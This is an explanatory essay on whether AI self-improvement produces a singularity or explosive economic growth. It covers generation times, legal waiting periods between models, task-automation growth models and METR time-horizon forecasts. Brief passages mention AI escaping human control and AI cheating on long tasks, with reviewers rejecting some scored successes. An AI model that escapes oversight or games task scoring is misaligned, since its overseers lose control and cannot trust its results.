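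Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described an early version of this process. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, Solomonoff reasoned, it would halve every two. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work of improving computers, and each doubling of their speed makes the AI researchers think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

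2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The gains easily meet their condition, so the result depends on the generation times. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the seventh takes 11 days and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too little time to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. But the times don't have to halve. For the times, the theorem requires only a finite total, which 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also have, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not.

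Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the tools around itself, take only seconds, but they cover a small part of AI development and would soon stop producing gains. Developing a new method of manufacturing chips can take decades. A successor that needs more hardware may even take longer to build than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take significantly longer from start to deployment.

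If each round multiplies A by the same factor and rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, progress accelerates while AI is shortening the rounds, then settles into a much faster exponential than before, and finally flattens as software nears its ceiling.

The next table shows how much the delay can matter, using the calculation by Chan and colleagues in which the pace of progress rises tenfold in 17 months. It keeps their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 but adds a fixed interval between models. Between models, the AI workforce's productivity stays constant while discoveries keep getting harder. The entries are multiples of the starting efficiency.

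| Months elapsed | Instant feedback | New model every 3 months | New model every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 | 8.5 |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | 107 | 24 |
| 36 | – | 290,000 | 520 |

As in Burtsev's model, the delay does not move the threshold from r = 1. When r is above 1, each generation in the long run raises A to roughly the power r, so growth is double-exponential. On retraining, Davidson replies that developers can keep shortening their training runs, but this restores the singularity only if they can do so without limit.

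### Waiting periods between models

A government could also set a minimum generation time by law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation that would stop AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself.

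Mathematically, a 14-day wait rules out a singularity just as a 90-day wait does, provided that every round of improvement has to include the wait, but the practical difference is large. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations before AI escapes human control and no progress during the waits. Even then, waiting 14 days per generation delays the escape by only 84 days. On the same assumptions, 90 days per generation would delay it by almost a year and a half.

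A forecasting model gives smaller delays for the longer wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

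That assumption matters because the proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve the tools around an older model, or advance in steps too small for the proposal to cover, and those loops would have no minimum length. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, which would help show whether a waiting period was lengthening the loop.

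### Limits to working in parallel

Generation times restrict how quickly gains feed back. The number of researchers who can do useful work at once may also be limited. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others.

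The discovery equation has no such limit. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers always make discoveries ten times as fast, whether the team starts with ten people or ten billion. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up research and recombining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, then determines the effective research effort.

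If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. In the notation used earlier, if the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^c, growth accelerates only if r × c is above 1. With r at 1.39, c would have to be above 0.72.

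Nobody knows the value of c. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data are little help in estimating c. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records, but that would raise the limit once without removing it. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time and record the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

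This objection applies to the number of researchers but much less to their speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that each AI system thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Even if extra copies achieved nothing, that speed would still shorten every step that consists of thought. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes the case for speed by imagining a company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's AI companies, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects that company to achieve much less should expect a large, fast AI workforce to achieve correspondingly more. However, faster thinking does not shorten a training run. Many of the run's computations have to happen in sequence, so developers need faster chips or better algorithms to shorten it.

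### Extreme growth without a singularity

Few people who take an intelligence explosion seriously expect anything to become infinite. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the idea, defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. Solomonoff's equations reached infinity about 11 years after AI matched the community of computer scientists. He said that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought a hundredfold increase in those years was very likely and compared its effect to a century of inventions arriving in one year.

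Ord agrees that growth without a singularity can be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

The argument does weaken forecasts that give a date for the singularity itself. For example, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with 5 per cent automation elsewhere, and gets a singularity within six years. A minimum generation time would remove the singularity from such a model and could delay the large gains before it.

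That delay is probably the more important effect. Suppose that software can become a million times as efficient before it reaches its ceiling. Under the assumptions of the last table, it gets there in 19 months with instant feedback, by month 39 with a new model every three months, and by month 54 with one every six. Without the ceiling, only the first of these paths would reach infinite efficiency in a finite time. Each extra three months per generation gives people more than a year longer to prepare for what AI can do at that level.

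## When does AI make the whole economy grow explosively?

AI research is a small part of the economy, and faster progress there need not make everything else grow faster. Economists also use "explosive" in two ways. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. Theorists usually mean a growth rate that keeps rising. An economy can meet either definition without meeting the other.

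### Ten thousand years of acceleration

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and extended it until it reached infinity, in November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). In 1993 Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years and tied it to a theory in which technology grows out of the economy itself. In this theory, a larger population produces more ideas, which improve technology and allow the economy to feed more people.

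Roodman fitted economic output, Y, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random shocks, the equation is

growth rate of Y = c × Y^B

The sign of B determines the type of growth, as the sign of λ − β does in the growth law for software. If B is positive, output reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's fitted curve passes $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, which implies a B of about 0.56. On this curve, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

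With random shocks included, the median date of the explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never comes is 1 in 10^69. That implausibly small figure allows for bad luck and for errors in the fitted parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and there are signs that it is. On the fitted curve, output should have been growing by about 6.4 per cent a year in 2019, but it had only doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7 per cent a year. When Roodman predicted growth at each date by fitting the equation only to earlier data, the predictions were too low for the nineteenth century and too high for the period since 1990.

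Even a simple model can produce explosive growth. Doubling workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. If people reinvest output in all four at the same rate, output in Roodman's illustration goes from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations. Solow's growth model avoids this because its technology and workforce grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output.

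For most of history, extra output produced extra people. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and that link broke. Davidson argues that this explains both the long acceleration of economic growth and the steady growth of the past 150 years. AI could restore the link by letting an economy use its extra output to build more labour.

### Slow tasks hold back fast ones

What share of labour would AI have to replace? *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models the economy as many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

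Output per worker then cannot exceed (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times its level without machines, however many machines there are, where b is the share of tasks that machines do. With σ at 0.3, this ceiling is 27 times that level if machines do 90 per cent of tasks and about 720 times if they do 99 per cent. Output per worker can keep growing while b rises, but its growth depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate.

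The ceiling disappears when b reaches 1. Machines can then build more machines without human labor, and every improvement in technology raises the growth rate. If machines also do all the research, output can reach infinity in finite time.

If σ is exactly 1, growth can also explode without complete automation. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines do and ξ (xi) the share of research tasks. With λ at 1, growth explodes if ξ/(1 − α) is above β. If the two shares are equal, the critical share is 75 per cent when β is 3 and 50 per cent when β is 1. But σ = 1 is a strict knife-edge. If σ is even slightly lower, unautomated tasks eventually cap the explosion. Aghion and colleagues find that if σ is above 1, accumulating capital can produce an explosion even without further automation, which is one reason they consider a σ below 1 the natural case.

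### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this argument using US data since 1950. They call the slow tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3.

Suppose cognitive work is a third of the economy by value and AI does all of it infinitely well. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by half, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple. These figures assume the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48 per cent, which is still far from explosive growth.

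For the long run, Jones and Tonetti let automation produce ideas and ideas produce automation. They derive an index of the strength of this loop, with a threshold at 1, and give a shortcut for calculating it:

index ≈ (p + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here p is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth rate of output. Jones and Tonetti assume that p is 0.5 per cent and g is 3 per cent. For US private business, x has been about 1.7 per cent, which gives an index of 0.98 (0.95 in their full calculation). If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry, at 4 per cent, the index would be about 2.

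| σ | x = 0.85% | x = 1.7% | x = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

Under the shortcut, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.32 or x from 1.7 to 1.75 per cent would push private business over the threshold. Nobody knows either number that precisely. To measure x, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated, decade by decade. They plan to repeat this process to get error bars. The left-hand column shows what happens if the tool overstated automation by a factor of two, a case they also test in their historical results.

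However, crossing the line would make little difference to anyone alive today. With the index at 0.95 and population growing by 1 per cent a year, the economy eventually grows by 19 per cent a year, which is very fast but not explosive in either sense. Growth rises so slowly that it is only 2.5 per cent in 2075. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, and if they can do everything, it becomes explosive. In the private-business version, these futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

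In the computer-industry version, growth reaches 9.6 per cent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The pace of automation therefore affects both which growth regime the economy enters and whether the effect is noticeable this century.

Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), posted in March, quotes a version in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040. It attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to their views on bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique posted in July, quotes growth of 13 per cent in 2040 for the fastest scenario. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

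### Automating production or automating research

Which work AI takes over also matters. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares an economy in which machines can do all production with one in which they can do all research.

If machines can do all production, the growth rate depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year. As technology improves, that number rises and growth accelerates. If technology improves at a steady rate, the economy does not reach a singularity, but it soon grows far faster than any economy has before.

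A fixed supply of land and other natural resources stops growth from accelerating, but growth can still be very fast. If these resources earn 5 per cent of income, the economy grows exponentially at 20 times the rate of technological progress. With technology improving by 1 per cent a year, the economy would double every three and a half years. Trammell and Korinek call the loss of acceleration "a technicality" when the land share is this small.

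Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If the number of AI researchers grows with the capital stock, explosive growth again requires r above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that r is about one third for the economy as a whole. At that value, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could still surge before settling at that rate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling every ten months.

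If machines do all the work in both goods production and research, and land still earns 5 per cent of income, technology raises output, some of that output is invested in more machines, and those machines do more research. In the condition ξ/(1 − α) > β, α is 0.95 and ξ becomes λ, so growth explodes if r is above 0.05. The estimate of one third is almost seven times that threshold. The prediction of explosive growth therefore doesn't need a close estimate of r, but it does depend on whether automation is complete and whether a resource scarcer than land limits growth.

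Trammell and Korinek expect full automation eventually, provided that machines able to do all work can be built at some cost. Wages rise as the economy grows, so even expensive machines would one day be cheaper than people, though this reasoning can't be used to predict when.

### A threshold for several sectors at once

Real automation will probably be uneven, with software research far ahead of chip design and chip design ahead of medicine. Davidson and colleagues model this as a network in which progress in one sector helps research in others. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

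The threshold depends on the strengths of all the links between sectors, arranged in a table, or matrix. Each entry is the percentage improvement in one sector that eventually follows from a 1 per cent improvement in another, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each pass around the network multiplies gains, once the mix of gains between sectors has settled.

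Here is an invented example with two sectors.

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Gain in hardware | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Neither sector can sustain its gains alone, because a gain in software shrinks to 0.7 of its size on each pass and a gain in hardware shrinks to 0.6. But each sector also improves the other. A 1 per cent gain in software produces further gains of 0.7 per cent in software and 0.3 per cent in hardware, and a 1 per cent gain in hardware produces 0.4 per cent in software and 0.6 per cent in hardware. Each pair adds up to 1 per cent, so the total gain stays the same size on each pass and the eigenvalue is exactly 1.

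Raising the 0.4 cross-link to 0.5 lifts the eigenvalue to about 1.04. When two sectors each fall short of 1 alone, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if the product of their cross-links exceeds the product of their shortfalls. The shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.12, and the change raises the product of the cross-links from 0.12 to 0.15. At 1.04, gains take about 17 passes to double, so if each pass took a year, this economy would look unremarkable for a long time.

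Someone who studied either sector by itself would conclude that progress must fade. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which software research is fully automated and 5 per cent of research elsewhere is automated, and they get a singularity within six years. That 5 per cent may therefore matter to the result, despite being small.

Suppose that r is 0.9 for software, so that a feedback loop in software alone would fade, and that AI does 5 per cent of chip research, in the sense that 1 per cent more AI labour raises chip research effort by 0.05 per cent. Trammell and Korinek put r for semiconductors at about 5, because chips have improved much faster than the research workforce has grown. Better chips and better software both increase the number of AI researchers, so the strength of the combined loop is 0.9 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.15. Automating 2 per cent of chip research would be enough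 to reach the threshold of 1. These values are illustrative, not the simulation's own, and the calculation assumes that companies keep replacing old chips with new ones.

Bottlenecks would weaken this result. With σ below 1, the automated 5 per cent matters less as AI labour becomes abundant, because people still do the other 95 per cent. Davidson and colleagues tested for such bottlenecks and found that they do not prevent the explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. As in the work of Aghion and colleagues, the outcome then depends on how fast the list of human tasks shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant.

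### Models that follow the path year by year

Two larger simulations join these loops to spending on AI. In Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, investment buys training compute, which raises the share of tasks AI can do, which in turn feeds back into research and output. In its best-known result, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE, has a similar chain, but its investors choose how much to spend by weighing future returns against present consumption.

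Most of the results these models report change gradually with the parameters rather than switching between ordinary and explosive growth. If the last tasks to be automated need much more computing power than the first, the time between 20 and 100 per cent automation lengthens smoothly, as does the time GATE takes to reach any given growth rate. A switch to explosive growth becomes possible only after the last human task is automated, because until then labour limits output. For planning the next ten years with either model, the computing power needed for the hardest tasks therefore matters more than the economy's long-run behaviour.

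### Evidence from slower economies

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 mostly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of that literature argues for a mean of 0.3, and two recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because firms that substitute capital for labour are partly automating new tasks, not only using less of an old one.

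They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If computers could easily stand in for other inputs, their share should have risen. This is good evidence that the tasks computers already did were poor substitutes for the rest. It is weaker evidence about a technology that keeps taking on new tasks, because each newly automated task pushes the machines' share back up.

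The links between sectors are harder to measure. The figure of 5 for semiconductors assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from progress in other industries. If they did gain, part of what looks like the industry's own feedback is a spillover from those industries. When the sectors improve together, the two are hard to separate in the data.

The dominant eigenvalue always lies between the smallest and largest row totals, which are 0.9 and 1.1 in the invented example. Each total measures how much one sector would gain if technology in every sector improved by 1 per cent. If every total were well above 1, or every total well below it, a modeller could identify the regime without estimating the individual spillovers separately.

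All these estimates come from economies in which people did the research and automation advanced slowly. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks in US business each year. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that needed more than high-level human supervision recently fell at a rate equivalent to halving every year. Automation may be slower in the rest of the economy, which includes Jones and Tonetti's kindergartens and old buildings that need rewiring. But if even a modest part of Anthropic's speed spreads to other businesses, the historical average of 1.7 per cent is a poor guide to x.

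The returns to research might change too. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of one third is based on a growing workforce of human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek cite work suggesting that the average researcher became less able as the profession expanded. Correcting for that raises the estimate to about three fifths. AI avoids this problem because a company can run as many copies of its best system as its chips allow. Large AI systems may also combine more ideas than one brain can hold, which would lower β.

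Both changes would push r towards 1, but Trammell and Korinek give a reason progress could still stall. Much useful knowledge comes from making and using things. Researchers can't learn how a new factory performs until somebody runs it, however many or brilliant they are. If research needs that kind of information, its pace eventually depends on the growth of ordinary production, even after AI does all the laboratory work.

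## Do forecasts of when advanced AI arrives hinge on one parameter?

Many forecasters predict when AI will reach some level of ability by extending a trend in what it can already do. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon stays finite if each doubling takes as long as the last, but it becomes infinite on a definite date if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, however small that percentage is.

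METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, so it measures how hard a task the model can do rather than how long the model works.

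Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its list in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit shows that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158 days. On that trend, the best models would now have horizons of 50 to 60 hours. METR cannot check this because it considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

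### Shrinking doublings

Suppose that the first doubling takes a time T and that each later one takes a fraction x less than the one before. Then n doublings take

T + T(1 − x) + T(1 − x)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − x)^n) / x

If x is positive, the total time cannot exceed T/x, however many doublings there are. With T at 4.5 months and x at 10 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. With x at 1 per cent, that takes 37.5 years. If x is zero or negative, the total time has no limit and the horizon never becomes infinite.

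The table gives the number of months needed to reach three targets when the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | 3.4 doublings | 10 doublings | 15 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 17.2 | 72 | 143 | never |
| Same length | 15.3 | 45 | 68 | never |
| 5% shorter | 14.4 | 36 | 48 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 13.5 | 29 | 36 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 12.7 | 24 | 27 | 30 |

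Going from 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure, to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, this saves less than two months compared with a constant doubling time. Over the 15 doublings from 15 minutes to about four working years, the same speed-up nearly halves the total time.

Even for the distant target, the forecast date changes smoothly as x crosses zero. Fifteen doublings take 72 months if each is 1 per cent longer than the last, and 63 months if each is 1 per cent shorter. The forecast date of a finite horizon is sensitive to x, sometimes very sensitive, but only the date of an infinite horizon appears or disappears at x = 0.

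### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the model behind the scenario's early dates, which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the company developing it can, but 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers.

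Their simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, rather than 50, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that every doubling takes the same time, 45 per cent that each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent that each takes 10 per cent more. Jurkovic gave 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

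The two forecasters differed much more about the target horizon. Jurkovic thought about six working weeks would be enough. Lifland's central estimate was ten working years, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. These very long horizons allow for METR's tasks being easier than real work, for example because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

How much this disagreement matters depends on x. If doublings keep a constant length, raising the required horizon from the bottom of Lifland's range to the top moves the arrival of a superhuman coder from 42 months away to 104. If each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, the same change moves it only from 28 months to 41. Someone who expects doublings to shrink can therefore work with a much less precise estimate of the required horizon.

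These months measure progress at the 2024 pace. The model then lets AI speed up research, so a month of progress can take less than a calendar month. Even the "exponential" branch therefore accelerates in real time, and setting x to zero does not remove acceleration from the forecast. With both effects included, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80 per cent range from October 2025 to 2039.

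Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts with a guess about when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, then adds time for obstacles such as large codebases and the lack of automatic feedback. Its median was December 2028. After allowing for factors that neither method covered, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The year 2027 was among the most likely single years, but many readers took the scenario to make a stronger claim.

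### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It objected that the date when the horizon becomes infinite, T/x, does not depend on the starting horizon. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would still reach an infinite horizon before the end of 2029. The model also fixed x at 10 per cent in every run of the shrinking branch, though titotal considered x one of its most influential numbers.

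titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable parameters, each grew faster than an exponential, and by eye they fitted the data about equally well. One used shrinking doublings, with x at 8.4 per cent, and reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months on that date. So even agreement that growth is faster than exponential would not settle the forecast.

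Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at only about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without any help from AI. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent since then.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traced this to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Correcting that alone moved the median by nine months. All the corrections and improvements together, including many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

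The project replied to the nanosecond objection that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. If doublings get easier because AI has become more capable, a much weaker AI belongs further back on the same curve. If each doubling before 15 minutes took 1/0.9 times as long as the one after it, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection well, but it is not evidence that x is positive.

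The project relies mainly on two arguments for this. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI arrives after finite progress, the trend must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This assumes that task length is measured by the time people need, and that the AI's success rate stays above the chosen level however long the task. Lifland and Jurkovic had originally called the second assumption unclear. titotal objected that an infinite horizon makes little sense, since a person given an absurdly long time could accomplish a great deal.

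Even if the argument is right, the horizon could double at a steady rate for years and start doubling faster only shortly before AI overtakes people at everything. The project accepts that this is conceivable but expects the acceleration to show earlier.

Its other argument concerns the nearer future. Long projects depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and an AI that has learnt them for a one-month project may need little more for a two-month one. titotal doubted this, because there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks. Lifland tried to quantify the intuition without first checking how the numbers would affect the forecast. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied an x of about 7 per cent, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30 per cent. If x changes that much with task length, a single value is a rough summary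 at best.

The project's own tests suggest that x was not the biggest weakness in the original forecast. In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland revised the model and measured how much each change moved the median. Most of the revision came from the feedback between AI and research, where a better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months. Making shrinking doublings less likely at first and more likely at longer horizons added five months, and allowing x to vary added one. However, a change can have a large effect on the later dates without moving the median much.

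### Could the data settle it?

In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Since then, the measured doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. Each doubling may now be taking less time than the last, or the trend may have shifted once to a faster exponential.

Part of the change came in early 2026, when METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of that update, predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets, because companies can't keep increasing that share so quickly. titotal pointed out that earlier releases could have a similar effect. If companies used to hold finished models back for months and now release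 them at once, the plotted trend looks steeper than the underlying progress.

An AI with a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling time of 4.5 months would reach 76 hours after a year if the doubling time stays constant, and 92 hours if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The difference is about a fifth. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changed by about as much, from 14.5 hours to 12. After two years the gap grows to a factor of 3.7, which should be easier to see. But in both cases the AI passes the 16-hour limit of METR's present tasks within two months, long before the gap is that large.

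Longer tasks would help, but someone has to spend weeks or months on each one to measure how long it takes a person. They also give AI more opportunity to cheat. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had scored as successes.

The choice of tasks may matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If a revised suite contained more of these tasks, the measured horizon would jump even if the AI had not changed. METR would have to run old and new models on the same long tasks to distinguish shrinking doubling times from the effect of a changed test.

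The AI Futures Project agrees that the recent speed-up is weak evidence and says it relies more on the conceptual arguments. Its view about which side of the threshold x lies on is therefore a judgement about how AI learns long tasks, and METR's data do little to confirm or refute that judgement.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, in which the horizon depends on "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The parameter x now applies to the effective compute that each doubling needs, and its median value is 8 per cent.

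By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had concluded that disagreement over the shape of the horizon trend could lead to "vastly different predictions", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

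The simple form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

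| Assumption changed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the date moves only three months earlier, because the target is close. Uncertainty about today's uplift matters far more, and better measurements could reduce it. The full model also includes feedback from AI research, but the project likewise considers the shape of the uplift trend much less important than that of the horizon trend.

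All three methods gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But the methods are not independent, because the same few people chose the parameters for each. The project acknowledges that these people may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already believed.

Different parameters matter most after coding is automated. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters disagree about the pace of that later stage mainly because of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and in particular how fast it improves as AI becomes more capable. On when an automated coder will arrive, Lifland attributed his largest remaining difference with Kokotajlo to intuition.

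### A surprise in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's study of Anthropic. They calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

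They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50 per cent. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

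The new date does not depend on further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no additional help from automation, and still got July or September 2027. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because progress in those runs was growing less steeply.

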